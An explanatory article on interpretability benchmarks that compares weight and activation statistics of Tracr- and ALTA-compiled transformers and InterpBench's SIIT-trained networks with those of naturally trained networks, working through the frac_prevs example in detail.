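# Weight and activation statistics that distinguish trained networks from hand-built or compiled ones

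## Trained, compiled and planted networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, from a neural network's internal numbers, which algorithm the network carries out. Their claims are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained network has learned. Researchers therefore often test a method on a network that contains a planted circuit, a known mechanism that its makers built in. Some write a program directly into the network, while others train the network until it follows a mechanism they chose beforehand.

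A method that finds a planted circuit may still fail on a naturally trained network, one whose weights come only from gradient descent on a task. (Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to lower its error.) Networks made for testing can differ from naturally trained ones in ways that show up in simple statistics of their weights and activations, and a method may be sensitive to those differences.

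Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a predictor on 25 small transformers with planted circuits and tested it on 16 others. The predictor scores how likely each connection in a transformer is to belong to the circuit. Its median AUROC on the test networks was 0.946, where AUROC is roughly the probability that a random true connection ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result somewhat overstates how well the predictor finds circuits, because the median planted circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections in its network. When the predictor could name no more connections than the true circuit has, about half of those it named were right (median precision 0.534), and it recovered just under half of the circuit (median recall 0.462).

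To keep the test networks separate from the training networks, Tan and colleagues grouped networks with matching programs or circuits, kept each group on one side of the split, and dropped 48 networks whose circuits duplicated those of 8 others. But the same process produced all 41 remaining networks. If that process leaves a distinctive pattern in the components of a circuit, a predictor trained only on planted circuits could have learned the pattern, and no split of the same collection would reveal this. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind. They also know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can compute the same score for one.

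### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are numbers stored in tables called weight matrices. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Together, these vectors make up the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so earlier layers can pass information to later ones.

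Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. In the notation of Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, where $x$ is the table of all token vectors, an attention head adds

$$A\,x\,W_{OV}, \quad \text{with } A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T}).$$

Each row of $A$ describes how one token's attention is divided among tokens. The softmax function turns raw scores into these shares, which are positive and sum to one. $W_{QK}$ therefore determines which tokens a head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what information it moves from them. Only attention heads move information between tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token separately and adds $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(xW_1)$ are the layer's neurons.

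A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a token is the letter x. A feature may have its own coordinate in the residual stream. Networks can also store more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. This is called superposition.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. All components add their output to one shared stream, so any component can in principle take input from any earlier one, and the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of components. The largest test network in the study by Tan and colleagues is tiny compared with a language model, but its graph has 128 nodes and 1,520 connections.

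### Three kinds of ablation

To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation with something else and observe how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a dataset. An interchange intervention, which some researchers call resample ablation, runs the network on a base input but gives the component the activation it would have had on a second, source input.

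The choice of intervention affects whether a component appears to be part of the circuit. If a head writes the number 3 on every input the task allows, zero ablation removes a value that later layers use, so the output may change and the head looks like part of the circuit. Mean ablation and interchange interventions replace the 3 with another 3, so the output stays the same. If a head instead writes +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no, and the two answers are equally common, its average is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation are then identical, and both erase the answer. An interchange intervention with a source input that has the opposite answer can turn a yes into a no. Interchange interventions therefore test what information a component carries about the input, while zero ablation also detects constant contributions that carry none.

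Even with a well-chosen ablation, the evidence from a natural network can be ambiguous. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit's task is to finish a sentence such as "After Ann and Bob had lunch, Bob gave the bill to" with the right name. Over 10,000 samples, an interchange intervention on a component inside the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for a component outside it. But some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. Intervening on the network's first MLP layer, which the original analysis did not study, changed the output 99.9% of the time. The circuit may be incomplete, or the network may have spare components that take over when one fails, and researchers can't tell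 which without knowing the true circuit.

### Ways to get an answer key

One remedy is to compile the network. A compiler such as Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and its user knows exactly what every weight is for. Setting the weights by hand gives the same knowledge. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) uses handcrafted networks to test feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Its designers deliberately gave up the realism of trained networks in exchange for control. A network trained on synthetic data may not learn the rule that generated the data, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well.

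Researchers can also train a network to match a given circuit. Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) does this by rewarding agreement with the circuit and penalising any effect of components outside it. The makers know which attention heads and MLP layers take part and which step of the algorithm each performs. They do not know how the weights inside a head perform that step, because Gupta and colleagues constrain whole heads and leave the rest to training. The knowledge also covers only inputs that belong to the task, since components outside the circuit may have an effect on other inputs.

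The remaining option is to fine-tune an existing language model, that is, train it further until it shows a chosen behaviour. Researchers call the result a model organism. Its makers know which behaviour they trained in and what data they used, but not which components produce that behaviour.

From compiling to fine-tuning, the networks become more like ordinary ones, but researchers know less about their mechanisms. This tradeoff is hard to avoid. Lindner and colleagues, for example, tried to make a compiled sorting network more realistic by using gradient descent to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it appeared to encode one of the key variables differently from the program, so the program no longer described it exactly.

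### Two standards of realism

A realism check tests whether a benchmark network resembles a naturally trained one. The result depends a good deal on which naturally trained network is used for comparison. Gupta and colleagues use networks of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the same task, and carefully describe their models as "realistic for their size". The comparison can also be with a large language model, which is what most researchers in the field eventually want to understand.

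A benchmark's compiled networks can resemble natural networks of the same size without resembling language models. For example, ordinary transformers have normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector before a component processes it. The benchmark transformers that Tan and colleagues used have none, because they inherit the compiler's architecture. In one of their realism checks, Gupta and colleagues gave the natural networks the same architecture as the compiled ones, so the natural networks presumably lack normalisation too. Comparing the two therefore cannot reveal this difference from ordinary language models. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues say that each of their models performs a single task and so has too few features to show superposition. A natural network of the same size, trained on the same task, would have little more to store.

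Comparing a benchmark network with a natural network of the same size holds the task and scale constant. Any remaining difference is an artefact, meaning a property that the benchmark network has because of how it was made and that a natural network doing the same task would lack. A comparison with a language model cannot separate the effects of production, size, data and architecture, but it bears directly on whether a result will carry over. If a benchmark network lacks some property of large language models, researchers should check a natural network of the same size before attributing the absence to the planted circuit, because the natural network may also lack it.

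### Errors in both directions

A signature is a measurable property of weights or activations that is typical of one way of making networks. It can make a method look too good in a test. In a network compiled by Tracr, every variable of the program has its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a method that inspects coordinates one at a time will find the variables immediately. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the stream would hide them. A rotation matrix $R$ turns the stream $x$ into $xR$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $R^{T}W$. Since $(xR)(R^{T}W) = xW$, each component still receives the same input, and with a matching change to what components write, the network computes the same function as before. The variables are now spread over many coordinates, so a method that relied on the axes no longer finds them. Its earlier score depended on how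 the compiler laid out the variables.

Testing on compiled or planted networks can also make a sound method look bad if the method relies on something that only natural networks have. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in order to separate features in superposition. Without superposition, it has nothing to separate. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because their models are very small and have few features.

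Methods that use gradients (how much the output shifts for a tiny change in an activation) may have a similar handicap. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to match the circuit perfectly, and they suggest this is one reason two gradient-based methods did poorly. The explanation is tentative, and small gradients do not hurt every method that uses them, since one that averages gradients over several points did about as well as the best method without gradients.

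Both errors limit what can be concluded from a benchmark result. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar, not as full validation. Gupta and colleagues claim more for their own benchmark, arguing that a method that cannot retrieve accurate circuits in these small networks will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. This holds for a method that needs nothing beyond what a small network with one circuit supplies, but not in general. A method designed around superposition may fail because the benchmark is unsuitable, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

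### Four signatures of ordinary training

Four properties of naturally trained networks could cause errors of either kind. The weight matrices of pretrained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra, meaning that for a weight matrix $W$, a few eigenvalues of $W^{T}W$ are far larger than the rest, and the largest ones thin out slowly, roughly as a power law. Large language models have massive activations, which are single values thousands of times larger than typical ones, at a few fixed coordinates and tokens. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) tends to grow during training, whereas a compiled network's norm is set by its compiler. Many neurons in trained networks are also polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

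## A compiled network: Tracr's program for counting tokens

A three-line program is enough to show where a compiled network's statistics come from. Lindner and colleagues use one called frac_prevs as their running example. At each position in a sequence, it gives the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
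frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program is written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. The first line works on each token separately, as an MLP layer does, and gives 1 for an x and 0 for anything else. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages is_x over the marked positions. A select and an aggregate together correspond to one attention head.

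### From program to weights in six steps

Tracr first traces the program into a graph. The tokens and their positions (the "indices") are the sources, frac_prevs is the output, and is_x lies between them.

Tracr next lists every value that each variable can take. The lists are finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance and the program is deterministic. They determine how the network stores each variable. A categorical variable gets a one-hot code, with one coordinate for each possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable gets a single coordinate that holds the number. In frac_prevs, tokens and positions are categorical, while is_x and frac_prevs are numerical.

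In the third step, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed attention and MLP blocks. An MLP block with categorical inputs is a lookup table. The table for is_x can be a single neuron that reads the coordinate for x with weight 1 and writes to is_x with weight 1. Tables with two inputs are much larger, because the block first encodes every pair of values and then looks up the answer for that pair. Two variables with ten values each need 100 neurons to encode the pairs. Each neuron responds to exactly one pair, so only one is active at any token.

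The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, always starting with attention. Since is_x needs an MLP layer, it goes into the first one, and the attention layer before it is unused. The attention head for frac_prevs needs is_x as input, so it goes into the second attention layer, and the MLP layer after it is also unused. Two of the four layers therefore add nothing to the residual stream. All three kinds of ablation replace these layers' zero output with zero, so any method that ranks components by the effect of ablating them will correctly give these layers no importance.

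Tracr then builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own coordinates, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. The variables occupy orthogonal subspaces (their directions are at right angles), so writing one never changes another. This is wasteful because the coordinate for is_x stays empty until the first MLP layer fills it, and keeps its value after the last layer that uses it.

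Finally, Tracr assembles the weight matrices, splits $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into the smaller matrices that transformer software uses, and sets the network's depth and width to fit. Lindner and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from the transformer they compile to. Normalisation would change a fraction of 1/3 before it reached the next component, by an amount that depends on the other values in the token's vector.

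### The input "bos x a c x", layer by layer

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input: presumably six for tokens (the letters a, b, c and x, a beginning-of-sequence marker written "bos", and a padding marker), five for positions, and one that always holds 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. For the input "bos x a c x", the stream ends up with these contents:

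| Coordinates | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (one-hot) | bos | x | a | c | x |
| Position (one-hot) | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Constant "one" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is_x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The embedding layer fills the first three rows. The first attention layer adds nothing, and the first MLP layer writes a 1 into is_x at both x tokens. The second attention layer then computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. This fraction is 1 at the first x, 1/2 at a, 1/3 at c, and 1/2 at the last token, where two of the four letters are x. The last MLP layer adds nothing, and the output layer reads the frac_prevs coordinate.

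The activations are sparse throughout. The five tokens have 14 coordinates each, for a total of 70 numbers. After the embedding layer, 56 of them (80%) are zero, and 50 (71%) are still zero at the end. No number in the stream is larger than 1.

The constant coordinate looks odd because it has the same value at every token of every input, and therefore zero variance. The network uses it to supply fixed amounts, such as a bias (a constant offset) in an MLP layer. Of the three kinds of ablation, only zero ablation changes this coordinate.

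### How attention becomes nearly binary

RASP's select gives a table of yes and no, but a transformer's softmax gives shares that are never exactly zero. Tracr gets close to yes and no by making the scores very large. It builds the score matrix as

$$W_{QK} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\tilde{W} + W_{BOS}\right), \qquad W_{BOS} = \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^{T}.$$

The matrix $\tilde{W}$ has a 1 for every pair of values that the program selects and a 0 for every other pair. The vectors $x_{\text{one}}$ and $x_{\text{bos}}$ are unit vectors along the constant coordinate and the coordinate for bos. Every token has a 1 in the constant coordinate, so $W_{BOS}$ gives the bos token a score of $\beta$ from every position. The factor $1/T$, an inverse temperature, multiplies all the scores and is 100 by default.

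The token a in the example shows the effect. The program selects the first x and a itself, so each has a score of 1. The later tokens c and x have a score of 0, and bos has $\beta = 1/2$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

| Attention from a | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before scaling | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share with $1/T = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
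| Share with $1/T = 100$ | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | about $10^{-44}$ | about $10^{-44}$ |

Without scaling, the network would write the two x tokens' combined share, 0.41, instead of the correct 0.5. Scaling makes the error far too small to appear in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits.

The bos token handles rows in which the program selects nothing. RASP allows such rows, but softmax shares always sum to one, so some token must receive the attention. With $\beta = 1/2$, bos scores below any selected token and above all the others, so it gets practically all the attention when nothing else is selected and practically none otherwise. In frac_prevs every letter selects at least itself, so only the bos token uses this default. Lindner and colleagues note that real models sometimes treat their first token similarly.

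Tracr counts tokens by setting $\beta = 1$, which makes bos tie with the selected tokens. If a head selects $w$ tokens as well as bos, bos gets $1/(1+w)$ of the attention, and the next MLP layer converts this to $w$. Tracr's sorting program uses this method to find each number's place, by counting the numbers that are no larger.

How much scaling a head needs depends on how close its scores are. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026) show theoretically that softmax transformers can imitate all-or-nothing attention at a temperature that depends on the smallest gap between the highest score and the rest. Tracr's scores are always 0, 1/2 or 1, so the gap is at least 1/2. At the default setting, a token with the highest score therefore gets at least $e^{50}$ times as much attention as any token with a lower score. The resulting attention patterns are easy to recognise because each row is split equally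 among some tokens and is practically zero elsewhere.

### What the weights look like from outside

Lindner and colleagues do not report summary statistics for their weights, but most of them can be derived from the construction. The second attention layer does all the averaging, and both of its matrices are 14 × 14. With five positions, $\tilde{W}$ contains 15 ones, one for each pair of positions in which the first is not later than the second. The bos term adds one more entry. $W_{OV}$ needs only one weight, to copy is_x into frac_prevs.

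| Matrix | Entries | Exact zeros | Values other than zero | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{QK}$ | 196 | 180 (92%) | 50, 100 | 6 |
| $W_{OV}$ | 196 | 195 (99.5%) | 1 | 1 |

Even someone who knew nothing about the program could see that 375 of the 392 numbers are exactly zero and that there are only four distinct values. Gradient descent starts from random numbers and adjusts them by small amounts that differ from weight to weight, so it is unlikely to produce many exact zeros or repeated values unless something in the training forces it to.

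The rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions it acts on, is harder to interpret. In any transformer, the rank of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ can't exceed the internal width of the attention head, which is usually much smaller than the width of the residual stream, so a low rank alone doesn't show that a network was compiled. A rank below the head's width is stronger evidence, because a head trained from random weights would normally have a rank equal to that width. The transformer software stores $W_{QK}$ as two factors, and how the compiler splits the matrix affects the number of zeros and distinct values in those factors but not the rank of their product.

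The singular values of $W_{QK}$ (the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}^{T}W_{QK}$) are just as unusual. They are about 351, 120, 76, 59, 52 and 50, followed by eight exact zeros. The first five come from the triangular pattern of ones that "not later than" produces, and the sixth comes from the bos term. The spectrum thus depends on one comparison in the program and one compiler setting, not on training data.

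The size of the weights is close to arbitrary. The norm of $W_{QK}$ is about 390. Halving $1/T$ from 100 to 50 would halve the norm but change the answers by less than one part in a billion. Comparing weight norms between a compiled and a trained network would therefore mostly measure the compiler's default value of $1/T$.

Rotating the residual stream removes only some of these properties, so even a rotated network would be easy to tell from a trained one. A general rotation spreads each weight over many entries, which removes the exact zeros and repeated values in $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, but it doesn't change the matrices' rank, singular values or norm. The attention patterns stay nearly binary, and the hidden neurons of the MLP layers fire exactly as before, since they are not part of the stream. The constant coordinate becomes a constant direction.

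### What the designers say about its limits

Lindner and colleagues group Tracr's limits under expressivity, efficiency and realism. RASP programs map a sequence to a definite output, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Circuits in real models often make some tokens more likely and others less likely, which Tracr cannot represent. Binary attention further restricts the possible algorithms. The researchers consider the efficiency problem easier to address, and they show that gradient descent can compress the 14 coordinates of frac_prevs into six without hurting its performance.

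They think a better compiler could remove many of these limits, for instance by learning each layer separately before assembling the network. But they expect compiled models always to be simpler than real ones and more likely to fit the ways researchers already think about transformers. RASP describes a transformer as a device that selects positions, averages values and looks up answers, so every network that Tracr produces can be explained in those terms. A method that assumes such explanations will do well on Tracr networks even if trained networks work quite differently.

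This is another reason to follow the designers' advice and treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. The designers also caution that a method may fail on compiled models because it relies on properties of real ones. That caution applies to the frac_prevs network, which has no superposition, no normalisation and no activation above 1.

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, take a similar view of what compiled networks are good for. They collected 121 RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them, the largest with 2.7 million parameters. Writing RASP by hand is slow, so they had a version of GPT-4 attempt every program. It got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 themselves. They checked each program and its compiled transformer against an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, so there is good evidence that the networks compute the functions they are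 labelled with.

Thurnherr and Scheurer say that Tracr weights differ greatly from trained weights in sparsity and matrix rank. They give no measurements, but their claim fits the figures for frac_prevs. They conclude that researchers should use the collection to test methods, not to develop them. This advice makes sense, because a method tuned on these networks would be tuned to one-hot codes and lookup tables. The regularities may also help decompilers, which are networks trained to recover a RASP program from its compiled weights.

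Their case for using the collection to test methods is weaker. They argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's, so failure on the collection would be strong evidence against that method. Sparse autoencoders are probably a counterexample, because they depend on superposition, which Tracr's networks lack.

### ALTA, a later compiler

Some of these properties could be specific to Tracr, so a second compiler is a useful comparison. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr. The language adds loops, which the compiler implements by repeatedly running layers that share the same weights.

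Most of these statistics also hold for networks compiled with ALTA. Like Tracr, ALTA gives each categorical variable a one-hot code on its own coordinates and each numerical variable a single coordinate. Its networks have no normalisation layers, which Shaw and colleagues say simplifies compilation. As in Tracr, attention is nearly binary because a sharpness setting, 100 by default, multiplies the scores.

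The MLP layers differ more. Tracr's lookup tables need an entry for every combination of input values, so their size grows exponentially with the number of variables. ALTA instead stores a list of rules, each of which changes one variable when certain conditions hold. One of its example programs computes parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, by moving along the string and flipping a running answer at every 1. One of the program's rules sets the current answer to 0 if the current position is not done, the position to its left is done, and both positions' answers are 1.

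A single neuron carries out this rule. It has an input weight of 1 on each of the four matching coordinates and a bias of −3, so its input is 1 when all four conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise. The activation function clips this to between 0 and 1, so the result is exactly 1 or 0. The neuron then writes +1 to the coordinate for "answer is 0" and −1 to the coordinate for "answer is 1". The parity program needs seven such neurons. Together, they have 14 input weights of 1, three output weights of 1 and seven output weights of −1, and the rest of their input and output weights are 0.

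ALTA's weights are therefore at least as easy to recognise as Tracr's. They again have many exact zeros and very few distinct values, and every hidden neuron is either fully on or fully off. Because all layers share their weights, every weight statistic is identical at every depth. ALTA uses ordinary bias terms in its MLP layers where Tracr uses a constant coordinate. It also lacks Tracr's default token, so if a head selects nothing, its output is undefined and the programmer must ensure that no later step uses it.

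The rules let ALTA compile much larger programs. Shaw and colleagues wrote one for SCAN, a benchmark that involves turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons, though it can need up to 512 layers. Greater scale thus doesn't make compiled networks look like trained ones, and Shaw and colleagues warn that the properties of compiled networks may not reflect those of trained models.

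Shaw and colleagues also examined whether training would change compiled weights. They considered only the MLP weights and used a loss that combines the error in reproducing the program's intermediate steps with a penalty on large weights. If the training data make every rule and condition necessary, a slight change to any single weight raises the loss. Otherwise, at least one weight has no effect on the error, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. Compiled weights can therefore be a local minimum of this loss, at least when only one weight changes at a time. Unlike ordinary training, however, this training supplies the program's intermediate steps, and the result doesn't imply that training would ever reach the compiled weights.

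In experiments on parity by Shaw and colleagues, the compiled networks were right on every test string, including strings longer than those in the training data. Transformers trained only on inputs and answers handled some longer strings but failed when a string contained more ones than they had seen in training. Shaw and colleagues found that this matched a different program, which adds up all the ones in a single step and then looks up whether the total is even. The compiled and trained networks thus seem to use different algorithms as well as different weights, so a method that recovers the step-by-step program from the compiled network has not been tested on the kind of solution that training tends to produce.

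## InterpBench: training a network to follow a known circuit

Tracr produces networks whose circuits are known exactly, but their weights look nothing like trained weights. InterpBench keeps the compiled program as the reference and uses gradient descent to set the weights. Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer both to give the right answers and to respond as the compiled network does when someone swaps its internal activations. Their method, SIIT, is a stricter version of interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed earlier.

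### How interchange intervention training works

IIT needs two networks. The high-level model $M^H$ implements the chosen algorithm, and in InterpBench it is nearly always a compiled Tracr network. The low-level model $M^L$ is the transformer being trained. An alignment $\Pi$ assigns each variable $V^H$ of the high-level model to one or more components of the transformer.

Each training step takes a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, picks one variable, and performs the same interchange intervention on both networks. Let $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of $M$ on $b$ when $V$ has the value it would have had on $s$. The loss compares the two outputs:

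$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big).$$

Loss is the cross-entropy for tasks whose answer is a category and the squared error for tasks whose answer is a number. Cross-entropy is small when the network gives the right category a high probability.

For example, the program frac_prevs can be run with x, a, c, x as the base input and a, x, x, c as the source. The first MLP layer of the compiled network writes is_x, which is 1, 0, 0, 1 on the base and 0, 1, 1, 0 on the source. When the source's values are swapped into the base run, the compiled network averages them and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. IIT trains the transformer to produce the same four fractions when its own first MLP layer's activation is replaced with the one from the source. To do this for all kinds of inputs, the transformer has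 to encode is_x in that layer's output in some form, but IIT doesn't specify which directions or weights it uses.

### The 3x + 2 example

IIT swaps only the components in the alignment, so it does not constrain the others. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this problem with the function $3x + 2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which is in the circuit.

Suppose the algorithm first computes $3x$ and then adds 2, and the network's output is the sum of its nodes $A$, $B$ and $C$. Node $A$ is supposed to hold $3x$. Gradient descent could arrive at

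$$A = 3x, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = 2 - x.$$

The sum is always $3x + 2$, so the network makes no errors. It also passes every IIT test. With base 1 and source 5, swapping $A$ gives $15 + 1 + 1 = 17$, which is what the algorithm gives when its intermediate value comes from 5. But swapping $B$ gives $3 + 5 + 1 = 9$ instead of 5. Node $B$ therefore affects the output even though the answer key lists it as having no effect, so a circuit discovery method that correctly reported $B$ would be marked wrong.

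### The strictness loss

SIIT also intervenes on components outside the alignment and penalises any change in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big).$$

Here $V^L$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. In the example, swapping $B$ now gives a penalty of $(9 - 5)^2 = 16$. The penalty is zero only if $B$ and $C$ are both constant, for instance $B = 0$ and $C = 2$.

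That solution still leaves part of the computation outside node $A$. Node $C$ supplies the constant 2, which only zero ablation would detect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that components outside the circuit can contribute constants.

A third loss, the behaviour loss, penalises wrong answers when there is no intervention. For the main models, Gupta and colleagues gave the behaviour loss and the IIT loss a weight of 1 each. The strictness loss had a weight of 10 for the frac_prevs task and between 0.4 and 1 for the other 15 tasks. The researchers trained each transformer until it passed every test on separate validation data, for swaps both inside and outside the circuit.

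The original strictness loss swaps only one component outside the circuit at a time. If two outside components carry the same information and either is enough, swapping one doesn't change the output, so the loss doesn't penalize them. For models they added later, Gupta and colleagues therefore chose each outside component with 50% probability and swapped all the chosen ones together. They also combined the three losses into one, which made training more stable.

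### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 86 transformers, 85 of which follow compiled RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of the published GPT-2 small circuit for the names task (indirect object identification). Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 main models and the indirect-object model, and added the other 69 afterwards. Of the 16 main tasks, 14 have categories as answers, such as whether a message is spam or whether a word's length is odd. The other two, Cases 3 and 4, have numbers as answers. Case 3 is the frac_prevs task, and the answer in Case 4 is the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones.

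The transformers based on compiled programs have up to four attention heads per layer. Tracr usually needs only one or two, so some heads can stay outside the circuit. A randomly chosen head performs each step of the program, in the same layer as in the compiled network. The indirect-object model has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of width 64. Its circuit has three steps, each assigned to an entire layer: one finds the position of a repeated name, one copies the name from that position, and one raises the scores of all the other names.

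InterpBench has fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 models as duplicates, and these share their circuits with only eight others. Many of the later tasks apply one function, such as squaring, cubing or taking the sine, to every element of a list, and a single MLP layer can compute any of these functions with a lookup table. Tan and colleagues also excluded one released model as defective.

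SIIT does not always succeed, either. Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 further TracrBench programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable models. A benchmark made this way contains only tasks on which the training worked, and these may be tasks whose circuits a transformer learns easily.

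### Effects inside and outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the transformers follow their circuits by ablating each component on its own and counting how often the answer changed. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted only changes of 0.05 or more. The table gives the median effect of components inside the circuit and the largest effect of any component outside it, for four of the 16 main tasks.

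| Task | Interchange: inside / outside | Mean ablation: inside / outside | Zero ablation: inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 (fraction of x) | 1.00 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.43 |
| Case 4 (brackets) | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Case 11 (counts by word length) | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.11 |
| Case 20 (spam) | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.10 |

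Interchange interventions almost perfectly separate components inside the circuit from those outside it in InterpBench models. Across all 16 tasks, the largest effect outside the circuit is 0.09, and most are 0.00. In GPT-2 small, the average effect is 0.028 inside the published circuit and 0.009 outside it. A threshold that separates the two groups is easy to find in an InterpBench model but may not exist in GPT-2 small.

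GPT-2 small is much larger and performs many other tasks, so this comparison alone cannot show that SIIT caused the difference. The transformers trained with plain IIT are better evidence because they have the same size and tasks as the SIIT models. Many of their components outside the circuit had large effects. Gradient descent apparently uses spare components when nothing penalizes their use, so the clean separation in the SIIT models is probably an artefact of the strictness loss.

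In about half of the 16 tasks, zero-ablating at least one component outside the circuit changes some answers. The effects are mostly small, but in Case 4, ablating the median outside component changes 75% of the answers, and ablating at least one changes all of them. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Most of the outside components with large effects had small, nearly constant activations, which fits the constant contributions that the strictness loss allows. The role of the few others is unclear.

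In case 20, by contrast, the circuit appears to consist of one component, and setting that component to zero changes no answers. The information must then reach the output by another route, perhaps directly from the token embeddings through the residual stream.

Removing everything outside the circuit at once also does more damage than the single ablations suggest. In Case 3, replacing any one outside component with its average changed no more than 9% of the answers. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all of them together, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 29% stayed within 0.1 and 84% within 0.25, but an error of 0.25 is large for a fraction between 0 and 1. Classification tasks held up better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a drastic intervention can push any network into states it never normally enters. Still,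 the known circuit does not always reproduce the transformer's behaviour on its own, and many discovery methods assume that a true circuit will.

### Two checks against natural networks

Gupta and colleagues tested the realism of their method in two ways, both times using natural networks as the standard. They trained the natural, IIT and SIIT networks with the same architecture as the compiled network and matched each component with its counterpart. The models in the benchmark have extra heads and a random assignment of steps to heads, so the results apply to them only indirectly.

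| Compared with the natural network | Divergence of weight histograms (Case 3) | Correlation of accuracy after ACDC (average of 5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

To compare weights, Gupta and colleagues took the output matrix of the first MLP layer in Case 3, made a histogram of its entries for each kind of network, centred it, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between histograms. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of weights in bin $i$ for two networks, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the histograms are identical. By this measure, the SIIT network is far closer to the natural one than the Tracr network is.

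This is one matrix from one task. The matrix only has to write is_x, so Tracr's compiled version is almost all zeros, and nearly any spread of small weights would look more natural. A transformer with random, untrained weights might also have a low divergence, and including one in the comparison would show how much of the result comes from training. A histogram also doesn't show how the weights are arranged in the matrix.

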